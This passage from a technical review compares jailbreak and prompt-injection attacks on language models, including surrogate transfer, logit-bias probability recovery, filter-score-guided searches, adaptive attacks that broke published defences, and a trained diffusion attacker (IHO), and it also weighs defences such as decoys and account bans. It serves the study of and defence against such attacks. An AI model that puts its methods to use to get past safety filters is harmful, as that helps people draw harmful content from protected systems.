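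| Everything except whether a filter blocked the prompt | Any difference between a near miss and a hopeless attempt | Searches that can learn from block decisions alone |

At every level, the attacker can also send prompts developed on a surrogate model.

### Combining several surrogates

A suffix that works on several surrogates is more likely to work on an unseen target, so attackers often search on a group of models at once. With GCG, an attacker can add the models' gradients together only if the models share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. This is because each gradient scores every token in one model's vocabulary at every position in the suffix. If one model reads "tutorial" as a single token and another reads it as "tut" and "orial", the second model has no score for the first model's token, and its later positions no longer line up with the first model's.

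RAILS, the random search that Nurlanov and colleagues introduced, doesn't have this problem. It swaps a token, turns the result back into text, and lets each surrogate split that text in its own way. It then adds up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}(s) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathcal{L}_j\bigl(\text{tokens}_j(s)\bigr)$$

Here $\text{tokens}_j(s)$ is the suffix $s$ split into model $j$'s tokens. The weight $w_j$ is larger for models that the search hasn't yet jailbroken. A gradient attack could probably do something similar by using every model's loss to choose among swaps, but the swaps would still be proposed using only one model's gradient.

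Nurlanov and colleagues tried the resulting suffixes on three closed models:

| Surrogates | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAILS: Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| RAILS: Llama 3 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| RAILS: Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| RAILS: Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| GCG | 53.5% | 19.5% | 12.5% |

In the paper's main comparison with GCG, RAILS has success rates of 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2%, but the 22.0%, for GPT-4 Turbo, comes from a different group of surrogates than the other two. When the same group is used throughout, RAILS succeeds on 12.2% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and GCG on 19.5%. There were only about 41 requests, so the two RAILS results are nine and five successes and the GCG result is eight, and neither attack has a clear lead on that model.

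The gap on Gemini is much larger. Some of it may come from how the attacks were tested. RAILS can send the target up to 20 suffixes per request, and two of GCG's three rates can't result from a test of 41 requests, so they probably come from another test.

Adding surrogates clearly helped on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini. Nurlanov and colleagues credit the mix of tokenisers, and they give the same explanation for the better result on GPT-4 Turbo when the group included Llama 3. But GPT-3.5 Turbo has the same tokeniser as GPT-4 Turbo, and the attack's success rate on it fell by 22 points when Llama 3 replaced Llama 2. The choice of surrogate seems to matter at least as much as its tokeniser.

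Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to other models. The longer ones probably exploit quirks of Llama 2 that other models don't share.

### Transfer to newer models

Suffixes transfer poorly to most newer closed models, as in the *Faster-GCG* experiments with Qwen3.5.

Results for prompt injection are similar. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* took GCG attacks that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. Attacks built for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B. The success rate of attacks built to work across many tasks fell less, from 47.5% to 36.0%. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time. The highest success rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5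 Flash.

Attacks in ordinary language can transfer much better. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, used an evolutionary search to write invented conversations that lead up to a harmful request. The attacker sends the whole conversation at once, including replies the target never gave. They developed the attacks on gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, and sent the 40 that had earned the top harm score to five closed models without changing them:

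| Target | Nearly complete harmful answer, or better | Fully harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

The model that judged these answers also guided the search, so some of the conversations may exploit its mistakes. That would inflate the rates on every target, but it wouldn't easily explain why the Claude models refused about 25 of the 40 outright while the others refused at most four.

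The choice of surrogate also made a large difference. Attacks developed on gpt-oss-120B succeeded 46–72% of the time on three other open models, while attacks developed on those models succeeded only 2–24% of the time on gpt-oss-120B. If this holds more widely, each well-protected open model gives attackers a better surrogate for closed ones.

A company can also stop users from sending invented model replies, which would weaken this attack. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues put each conversation into a single message, the average rate of fully harmful answers on four open models fell from 90.0% to 29.0%. This test probably overstates the benefit, because the search had optimised the conversations for their original format. An attacker who searched for single messages from the start would probably exceed 29.0%.

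### Using a surrogate and the target together

A pure transfer attack gets no feedback from the target until the search is over. Two attacks from 2024 instead query the target throughout the search and use a surrogate model to choose the queries.

PAL, from Sitawarin and colleagues, starts with a suffix that already works on the surrogate, then repeats three steps:

1. Use the surrogate's gradient to propose 128 changed suffixes.
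2. Keep the 32 with the lowest loss on the surrogate.
3. Query the target with those 32, and continue from the one with the lowest loss on the target.

The surrogate's gradient only has to be a rough guide, because the attack uses the target's own loss to choose which suffix to keep. With Vicuna-7B as the surrogate, PAL got harmful answers from a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 70% of 50 requests, at an average cost of $0.53 per jailbreak. TAP reached 58% at $1.68 per jailbreak. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried training the surrogate on the target's answers during the attack. This raised the rate to 74% but lowered it on Llama 2 from 48% to 42%, and both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

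Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, use no gradients. Their attack makes 8,192 random swaps, ranks the results by a surrogate model's loss, and sends the best 32 to the target model. The target had to write a particular harmful string word for word, which is harder to achieve than an ordinary jailbreak. On a GPT-3.5 model, the attack succeeded for 86.0% of the strings for at most 20 cents each, though a well-chosen starting prompt was enough for 28% of them.

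The surrogate in that test was the base version of Mistral 7B, which has no safety training. It would be a bad choice for pure transfer, because "jailbreaking" it with a suffix is little evidence that the suffix will work on a target that refuses. The attack can still use it to estimate which text makes a given string likely, then correct the errors by querying the target. In a direct comparison of the two methods, with one size of Vicuna as the surrogate and another as the target, pure transfer never produced the required string, while the combined attack did so 38.8% of the time.

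Hayase and colleagues conclude that "defenses that rely exclusively on breaking transferability will not be effective". That seems right for a company that reveals token probabilities, because both attacks need the target's loss.

They also tried their improved search on Vicuna-7B without a surrogate. It needed about half as many queries as the original GCG when it used gradients, and it still beat the original by about 30% when it used random swaps instead.

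### Hiding the probabilities

OpenAI has made its token probabilities harder to get in stages. In about September 2023, it stopped returning probabilities for text that the user supplied, which had been the simplest way to score a target prefix. Users could still see the five most likely next tokens, and could add a bias to any token's raw score. An attacker could therefore push an unlikely token such as "Sure" into the top five, read its inflated probability $q$, and undo the effect of the bias $b$:

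$$p = \frac{q}{e^{b}(1-q)+q}$$

If a bias of 10 raises a token's probability to 18%, its probability without the bias is about one in 100,000. In March 2024, OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the list of likely tokens, so this method no longer worked. Hayase and colleagues noted in May 2024 that a slower and more expensive method remained.

In early 2024, according to Sitawarin and colleagues, Cohere's API returned probabilities for every token and Anthropic's returned none. Companies may have changed this since. Researchers still design attacks that use probabilities. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who gets probabilities or safety scores from the API, or estimates them with a surrogate model.

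An attacker who can't see probabilities could send the same prompt repeatedly and count how often the answer begins with "Sure". But early in a search, the chance of that may be around one in a million, so 1,000 samples would probably contain no "Sure" even if a new suffix made it ten times as likely. Hiding the probabilities therefore removes the signal early in the search, when the attacker most needs it.

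Withholding probabilities does much less against attacks that need only the model's text responses. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that removing probabilities wouldn't stop PAIR or TAP and would make the API less useful to honest developers.

A safety filter's scores can also guide an attack. In early 2024, OpenAI's moderation service scored each text from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm. Hayase and colleagues used those scores as their loss and found a 20-token suffix that got 99.2% of unseen harmful strings past the filter. About 34% of the full set of strings passed without any suffix.

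If the filter reports only whether it blocked a prompt, most search methods have no information to guide them. But in February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack using only this feedback had beaten classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Giving the attacker false feedback

A company can also return misleading information. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built a defence called ProAct that tries to convince an automated attacker that it has already succeeded:

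1. A judge checks whether the target model has refused a request for safety reasons.
2. If it has, a second model writes a decoy, which looks like a harmful answer but contains nothing harmful. This model sees only a short summary of the request.
3. Another judge assesses the decoy, and the second model rewrites it until that judge takes it for a real jailbreak or the rewriting budget runs out.

An attack such as PAIR stops when its own judge reports success, so a convincing decoy response ends the search. These are the success rates on 100 requests, without and with ProAct. DAGR is another rewriting attack, and X-Teaming works over several turns of conversation.

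| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 65% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 45% → 1% | 2% → 0% |
| TAP | 84% → 4% | 0% → 0% | 68% → 9% | 2% → 0% |
| DAGR | 93% → 34% | 78% → 14% | 88% → 33% | 38% → 6% |
| X-Teaming | 98% → 61% | 79% → 69% | 94% → 28% | 37% → 18% |

ProAct acts only after a refusal, so it can't help when the first prompt works. This may be why it is less effective against the two stronger attacks. Letting other filters trigger the decoys helped in some cases. With an output filter added, X-Teaming's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini fell to between 0% and 2% across four sets of requests, but DAGR's stayed between 30% and 41%.

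Zhao and colleagues argue that attackers can use honest refusals to improve their attacks. Among PAIR attacks that got past an input filter, 12% did so at the first step, 36% by the third and 100% by the fifth. These figures are weak evidence because they exclude failed attacks, so the total had to reach 100%. The share would also rise with repeated tries even if the attacker learned nothing. A better test would compare PAIR with a version that doesn't receive the refusals.

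The paper reports no test against an attacker who knows about the decoys. Such an attacker could keep trying after the first apparent success and check the answers more carefully. Many of the decoys were encoded text, and decoding it reveals that it is worthless.

Decoys could still slow an attacker down. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, an average of 91% of decoys fooled the judges. If one prompt in 100 works and the model answers the other 99 with decoys, an attacker whose judge is equally easy to fool will see about 91 apparent successes, of which one is real.

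The defence may also affect honest users. Zhao and colleagues found no loss of ability on a standard test of following instructions, but such tests contain few requests that a model would refuse. If the model mistook a harmless question for a harmful one, the user would get a fake harmful answer instead of a plain refusal, and might not realise what had happened.

### Query limits and account bans

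Limiting the number of tries helps most when the model is already hard to break. In Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' tests on open models, ten tries per request produced a nearly complete harmful answer to every request on Qwen3-8B and to 96% of requests on Llama 3.1 70B. On gpt-oss-120B, the most resistant model, the rate was 40% after ten tries, 74% after 50 and 90% after 100. Allowing ten tries instead of 100 would therefore have more than halved the attack's success rate on gpt-oss-120B, but would have done almost nothing to protect Qwen3-8B.

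A simple limit on queries also restricts honest users, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. Companies can instead look for signs that someone is searching for a jailbreak, such as a long run of blocked prompts or many near-copies of one prompt, and ban the account.

Suppose a company bans any account after 20 blocked prompts. An attacker who needs 10,000 tries, nearly all of them blocked, will need about 500 accounts. An honest user who has one in 1,000 prompts wrongly blocked will have about two blocked after 2,000 prompts, and has almost no chance of reaching 20 if the errors are independent. But the errors often won't be independent, since a biologist or a security researcher may set off the same filter every day.

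AISI's search for an attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The accounts it used to attack OpenAI's system were exempt from bans, and AISI says repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. It recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because improving a filter that judges each interaction separately may not be enough.

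*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* reports that OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during preliminary experiments, although they had a research access grant for this kind of testing. They avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons and attacked GLM-5.3-Flash instead. One suspension doesn't show how reliably or quickly OpenAI catches attackers, but it suggests that published attack results may be less informative about the companies that monitor most closely, since outside researchers have more trouble testing their models.

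Hiding the gradient removes one guide to where working inputs are, but an attacker can replace it with random swaps, a judge or a surrogate. Detecting the search instead targets the large number of failed attempts that all searches on the live model make. Detection can therefore work against attacks that never used a gradient, and less efficient searches are easier to catch.

Neither measure removes the inputs that break the model. An attacker who finds one elsewhere can use it in a single query that looks much like any other. A company also can't monitor searches that attackers run on open models on their own computers, so detection gives them a reason to do most of their searching on these surrogates. The attacker model in the GLM study did at least as well this way, succeeding on 92.5% of requests after training on an open Qwen model and 85.0% after training on GLM itself.

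## Two broad tests of defences with learning attackers

PAIR's attacker model reads its failed attempts at a request, but its weights never change, so nothing carries over to the next request. Two studies, from October 2025 and June 2026, trained attackers on the results of the attackers' own attempts and tested them against a wide range of defences. Both studies broke circuit breakers, which had resisted GCG, without using the target's gradients, though neither was designed to test for gradient masking.

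### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of attacks or a weak search. The group wanted to know how well the defences would resist an attacker who had studied them and was willing to put a lot of resources into breaking them.

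All their attacks repeat four steps: propose prompts, score them on the defended system, select the most promising, and update whatever generates the next prompts. The four versions of the attack differ mainly in where the prompts come from.

The gradient version is ordinary GCG.

The reinforcement learning version trains an attacker model that has no safety training of its own. The attacker reads the part of the defence's paper that explains the method, sends a prompt, sees the reply and its score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions on the same request, a training method called GRPO changes the attacker's weights to make the better sessions more likely. If session $i$'s best score is $r_i$, GRPO in its usual form weights that session by

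$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If one session scores 1 and the other 31 score 0, the success gets a weight of about 5.6 and each failure about −0.18, so the attacker learns a lot from one lucky session. If all 32 score 0, it learns nothing. Training against Data Sentinel, one of the prompt injection defences, followed this pattern. Nearly every prompt scored low at first, then a few partly worked and the attacker quickly refined them.

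For the jailbreak defences, the score combined a classifier's rating of the answer with the probability that the target model assigned to a harmful text. The attack therefore needed access to the target model's probabilities, but not its gradients.

The third version is an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the mutations. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a sample of earlier prompts with their results and writes eight new ones. Another model comments on each result and grades it from 1 to 10. The program groups prompts by length and by how unusual they are, and keeps the best in each group so that one good idea doesn't crowd out the others. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

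For the last version, which used human attackers, Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote prompts by hand and watched how the target responded.

Nasr and colleagues prefer the three versions that work directly on text. GCG computes its gradient on embeddings and then has to convert the result into real tokens, which they blame for its brittleness. A text search also treats the defended system as a single unit, so the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through every part. Text provides more feedback as well. They found that their evolutionary search was close to random when it had only a success-or-failure score, and that adding log-probabilities didn't help, but the target's written replies and the critic's comments did.

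### Two jailbreak defences and ten against prompt injection

Only two of the 12 defences, circuit breakers and RPO, were tested as jailbreak defences. RPO adds an optimised string to the user's prompt to make the model more likely to refuse. On *HarmBench* requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers and 98% of the time against RPO.

Nasr and colleagues also ran GCG on only one defence, RPO. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, so RPO's gradients were still useful to an attacker. They didn't run GCG on the circuit breaker model, so their result for that model doesn't help explain why GCG misses the prompts that break it.

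The other ten defences try to stop prompt injection. Two of them, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model to ignore instructions that appear in the data it reads. The reinforcement learning attack beat StruQ in every case tested. The evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks. A third, Data Sentinel, checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading suspicious text. The trained attacker got past that check and redirected the model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy.

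The evolutionary search took on the remaining seven defences in simulated office, travel and messaging software. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still takes the same actions. The other four are detectors. "Fixed attack" in the table is a standard injection that doesn't adapt:

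| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
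| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so testing with it alone would have made every defence look perfect. On Gemini, three of the four detectors let through at least 90% of the search's attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that spotlighting and sandwiching add no robustness. That conclusion fits the results for Gemini better than those for GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. The size of that drop is uncertain because each figure comes from only one search on each of about 80 scenarios, and results varied a lot between runs.

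As a group, people did better than the search. On the 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model that both attacked, the search succeeded on 69%, while every combination was broken by at least one competitor. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario and the search had one run. Of the three competitors who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. All 29 were prompt injections, so the result is only indirect evidence that people would also beat automated searches at jailbreaking.

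The study is good evidence that a determined attacker can break these defences, but much weaker evidence of how much harder they make the attacker's job. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack separately for each defence and could have switched to another if the first had failed. Their attacks also used a lot of compute. One update of the reinforcement learning attacker takes 160 queries per request, and the evolutionary search ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with its maximum reasoning budget. For circuit breakers and RPO, there is no matching run on an undefended model to show how much effort the defence added.

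### An attacker trained on better and worse prompts

The reinforcement learning attack also depends on a private model, and its code isn't public, so a developer can't simply run it on a new defence. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, first posted in June 2026 and revised in October, presents Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), an attack intended for anyone to run on any defence without redesigning it.

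The attacker starts as a small diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but this kind begins with a row of blanks and fills them in any order. Researchers had already used such a model for jailbreaking, in an attack called inpainting. They gave it a harmful request and the start of a compliant answer, and had it fill in text that would plausibly connect them. Inpainting needs no information from the target. IHO starts with this attack and then trains the model on what works.

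The researchers trained one attacker per target on 60 requests, in six cycles:

1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts, about 256 for each request.
2. The target answers them, and a judge called StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 to 1.
3. For each request, a program takes the eight or so best prompts, if they score at least 0.35, and pairs them with the worst.
4. Training makes the attacker more likely to write the better prompt in each pair and less likely to write the worse one, until its average score stops improving.

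The training loss is that of direct preference optimisation, a method that developers more often use to train a model on people's preferences between answers. Write $p^+$ for the better prompt, $p^-$ for the worse one, $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the attacker now gives a prompt and $\pi_0$ for the probability it gave before training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^+)}{\pi_0(p^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^-)}{\pi_0(p^-)}\right]\right)$$

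Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ was 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the attacker makes the better prompt ten times as likely as before and the worse one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

This loss has a gradient, but only with respect to the attacker's weights. IHO needs only written answers from the target, so it can treat a model and its filters as one system.

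The attacker learns nothing from a request until some prompt for it scores at least 0.35, so the judge has to give credit for partial success. StrongREJECT scores refusals as zero and grades other answers on how specific and convincing they are. The choice of judge matters especially for circuit breakers, which often make the model write gibberish. Two other judges the researchers tried gave that gibberish high harm scores, and an attacker trained on those scores could have learned to elicit more of it.

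### Results at 512 answers per request

Besides circuit breakers, the study tested two defences that adapt adversarial training to avoid a slow search over tokens. Latent adversarial training uses gradients to find changes to a model's internal activity that would make it give a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse while those changes are in place.

Continuous adversarial training, from Xhonneux and colleagues, changes the embeddings of the harmful request instead. It trains the model to refuse the altered request, and also trains it on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

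Each attack got 512 answers per request from the target. These are the success rates on the 60 training requests, counting an answer as a success if StrongREJECT gave it more than 0.8. Human checks of the answers lower some of the rates:

| Defence | GCG | IHO |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 62% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 57% |

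Lowering the threshold to 0.5 changes the results, especially for latent adversarial training. The next table uses the lower threshold and adds undefended models, two systems with a detector that reads both prompts and answers, and three other attacks. Here PAIR runs 512 parallel conversations of one round each. GCG can't run through the detector.

| Target | GCG | Best-of-N | PAIR | Inpainting, untrained | IHO |
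|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 100% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | – | 85% | 85% | 83% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87% | 100% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 7% | 55% | 48% | 83% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers with detector | – | 40% | 38% | 70% | 100% |
| Latent adversarial training | 48% | 0% | 68% | 80% | 100% |
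| Continuous adversarial training | 5% | 0% | 80% | 68% | 100% |

Against latent adversarial training, GCG got moderately harmful answers to almost half of the requests but highly harmful answers to only a tenth. IHO's perfect scores also depend on using the lower threshold for harm.

To avoid choosing a threshold, the researchers propose a measure that averages over all of them. Suppose $k$ of a request's $m$ answers score above a threshold $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen answers does so is

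$$1 - \binom{m-k}{n}\bigg/\binom{m}{n}$$

They average this over every $n$ up to $m$, every $\tau$ from 0 to 1, and all requests. If four answers score 0.51, 0, 0 and 0, the attack counts as a success at a threshold of 0.5, but the new measure gives it only 0.32. If all four score 0.49, the attack counts as a failure at that threshold, but the new measure gives it 0.49. By this measure, GCG scores 0.12 on circuit breakers, 0.41 on latent adversarial training and 0.03 on continuous adversarial training, while IHO scores 0.79, 0.75 and 0.76. IHO leads by a wide margin on all three, but GCG's result on latent adversarial training no longer looks like an almost complete failure.

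IHO did about as well on 40 requests that it hadn't trained on. The researchers also rescored those answers with the *HarmBench* judge, in case the attacker had learned to exploit StrongREJECT. At the stricter threshold, IHO reached 60% on circuit breakers and 53% on each of the other two defences, while untrained inpainting reached 50% on circuit breakers and 33% and 28% on the others. The attack therefore wasn't just exploiting one judge, though on circuit breakers the gain from training was only four requests out of 40.

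When the researchers trained PAIR's attacker model in the same way for three cycles, its success rate rose against every model tested except the circuit-broken one. Against that model, the average harm score on the training requests rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but fewer answers scored above 0.8. The researchers suspect the attacker had learned to ask for something milder, which earned a modest score more reliably.

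IHO did considerably better than the other attacks against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model served with an additional detector. Each attack had 128 attempts per request.

### Does masking explain the gap?

IHO's lead over GCG is weak evidence of gradient masking, because the two attacks differ in much more than their use of gradients.

IHO's lead over GCG probably comes partly from its objective, and that part would remain even if GCG's gradients were perfect. IHO aims for harmful answers, while GCG normally aims for a compliant opening. Geisler and colleagues had already made GCG more successful against circuit breakers by having it aim for harmful answers too. In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that scores based on a compliant opening can't distinguish a cautious hedge from an answer someone could act on. Their gradient-free attack changes words in the prompt, using a small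 model to score the replies, and reached a success rate of up to 89% on open models.

The budget of 512 answers also favours IHO over GCG, because IHO could use it on 512 separately written prompts. GCG ran for 500 steps, with 50 answers sampled at each step, and only the last 512 answers counted. Those answers came from the last ten or eleven suffixes, each differing from the next by at most one token, and Nurlanov and colleagues had found that such near-copies tend to fail together.

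However, the budget leaves out the computation each attack used beforehand. GCG probably used more, so its failure wasn't due to too few tries. IHO's training took about 92,000 answers from the target, or 1,536 per request. GCG usually uses 256,000 evaluations per request, although an evaluation takes less computation than writing a full answer.

Untrained inpainting gets no gradient, score or feedback from the target while writing its prompts, yet at the lower threshold it succeeded on 83% of requests to the circuit-broken model, compared with 7% for GCG. Since inpainting doesn't search the target, its advantage must come from the prompts themselves, which are a kind of input that the defence handles badly. IHO attackers trained on one heavily defended model also transferred well to the others, so the three defences seem to share this weakness, which looks more like R2D2's overfitting than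 like masking.

Best-of-N gives evidence that latent adversarial training makes a model more robust to at least some attacks. On undefended Llama 3, it succeeded on every request at the lower threshold. After latent adversarial training it succeeded on none, and the same happened on the 40 unseen requests. Best-of-N doesn't use gradients, so hiding them couldn't have stopped it. The training must have eliminated scrambled prompts that work, or made them extremely rare. GCG had a 48% success rate on the same model, so the model's gradients can't be completely useless, unless GCG's random choices among candidates account for all of its success.

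Masking is harder to rule out for continuous adversarial training. The defence trains a model against changes to its embeddings, and GCG computes its gradient on those same embeddings. A model could learn to resist the attacks used in training by distorting that gradient, as image classifiers did when trained on single-step attacks. GCG's 5% success rate would fit this explanation. Best-of-N's 0% suggests that the training also removed some working prompts. But the study lists this model as a version of Llama 2 and includes no results for an undefended Llama 2, so it is impossible to tell how much of either attack's failure came from the training rather than the original model.

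## Success and cost compared across the cases

IHO's 512 answers per request and GCG's 256,000 evaluations are hard to compare because generating an answer takes more computation than scoring a suffix. These counts also leave out the computation needed to train an attacker or the effort of writing a template.

The table below lists what each of the main attacks needs. The success rates come from tests with different requests, budgets and judges, so they show roughly where an attack works but are a poor basis for ranking attacks.

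| Attack | Access | Feedback | Typical cost per request | Easier target | Harder target | Would masking the target's gradient stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box | Gradient and loss | 256,000 evaluations | Vicuna-7B, 99% | Llama 2, 56% | Yes, unless it picks candidates at random |
| RAILS | Score | Loss | 410,000–614,000 evaluations, fewer if it stops early | Vicuna, 100% | Llama 2, 90% | No |
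| Random search in a template | Score | Probability of one opening token | Usually up to 10,000 evaluations | Mistral 7B, 100% | Llama 2, 100% | No |
| AutoDAN | Score | Loss | Up to 6,400 evaluations | Vicuna-7B, 92% | Llama 2, 66% | No |
| PAL | Score, plus a surrogate's weights | Surrogate's gradient, target's loss | Up to 25,000 queries | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 70% | Llama 2, 48% | No |
| PAIR | Text-only | Judge's verdict | Up to 90 queries | Vicuna-13B, 88% | Llama 2, 4% | No |
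| TAP | Text-only | Judge's score | 16–116 queries on average | GPT-4o, 94% | Llama 2, 4% | No |
| Best-of-N | Text-only | Judge's verdict | Up to 10,000 queries | GPT-4o, 89% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% | No |
| Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker | Score | Judge's rating, target's probabilities | 160 queries per training update | – | Circuit-broken model, 100% | No |
| IHO | Text-only | Judge's score | 1,536 answers in training, then 512 | Qwen2.5-7B, 87% | Circuit-broken Llama 3, 62% | No |

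### What the gradient costs

Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For a model with $N$ parameters reading or writing $k$ tokens, the standard estimates are

$$\text{forward pass} \approx 2Nk \qquad\qquad \text{backward pass} \approx 4Nk$$

An evaluation is one forward pass. A gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass, so it costs about as much as three evaluations. GCG computes one gradient per step and then tests 512 candidates, which makes the gradient's share of the cost

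$$\frac{3}{512+3} \approx 0.6\%$$

Over 500 steps, computing the gradient takes as much compute as testing 1,500 candidates, out of a total equivalent to 257,500. An attacker who switched to random search could therefore test only three more candidates per step. The main obstacle to using the gradient is getting the model's weights, and for an attacker who already has them, it is worth using even if it helps only slightly.

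How much compute a gradient adds to each step depends on the batch size. Random search in a template tests one candidate at a time, so computing a gradient first would make each step take about four times as much compute.

RAILS needed an average of about 12,000 evaluations for its first success on Vicuna and 177,000 on Llama 2. Nurlanov and colleagues report that the number of rounds on Llama 2 varied widely, averaging 173 with a standard deviation of 145. If the averages cover only successful attacks and each failure used the full 600 rounds, RAILS needed about 244,000 evaluations per success on Llama 2. One full GCG run uses about as many, but GCG can stop early too, so this doesn't show that RAILS needs fewer evaluations.

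### Computation, queries and training

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation a step of each attack takes compared with writing one 256-token answer, in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. A GCG step takes as much computation as 92 answers, so one answer takes about as much as five or six GCG evaluations. At this rate, a 500-step GCG run takes as much computation as 46,000 answers. IHO's 512 answers equal less than six GCG steps, and the 10,000 tries of Best-of-N equal about 109 steps. These comparisons are rough because the rate changes with the length of the prompts and answers.

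At the same rate, an attacker who reads one answer after every round of RAILS to decide whether to stop early adds less than 1% to the computation.

An attacker running an open model needs GPU time, and nobody else sees the failed attempts. On a company's API, the attacker pays for queries and risks a ban, so 256,000 evaluations are a much bigger obstacle there than on a private computer. More queries don't always cost more, however. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, PAL sent many more queries than TAP but cost about a third as much per jailbreak, probably because PAL needs only the probabilities at the start of a reply, while TAP needs full replies and two other models.

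Training one IHO attacker model requires 1,536 answers per request when it is used on 60 requests, but would require only about nine per request if the same model were used on 10,000. This saving depends on the attacker model still working on the new requests and targets. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* reports good transfer to new requests and between models of similar robustness, but attackers trained on weakly protected models did badly against well-protected ones.

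Counts of computation also leave out human work. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, point out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack that needs no computation. AutoDAN and random search in a template both start from text that people wrote earlier, so their counts understate the work involved. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such text has limited value to an attacker because developers will probably patch their models against it.

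### Five attacks on ten models

Boreiko and colleagues also ran one of the broadest comparisons of success and computation, testing five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. They counted the operations run by any attacker or judge model as well as by the target. Every target had Llama 2's safety instructions as its system prompt. The last column gives the results after they added a filter for improbable text and adapted each attack to it.

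| Attack | Uses gradients | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna-13B | Average of ten models | Average with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search in a template | No | 82% | 97% | 98% | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Yes | 36% | 10% | 70% | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | No | 1% | 2% | 67% | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | No | 4% | 4% | 19% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | No | 3% | 5% | 32% | 10% | 10% |

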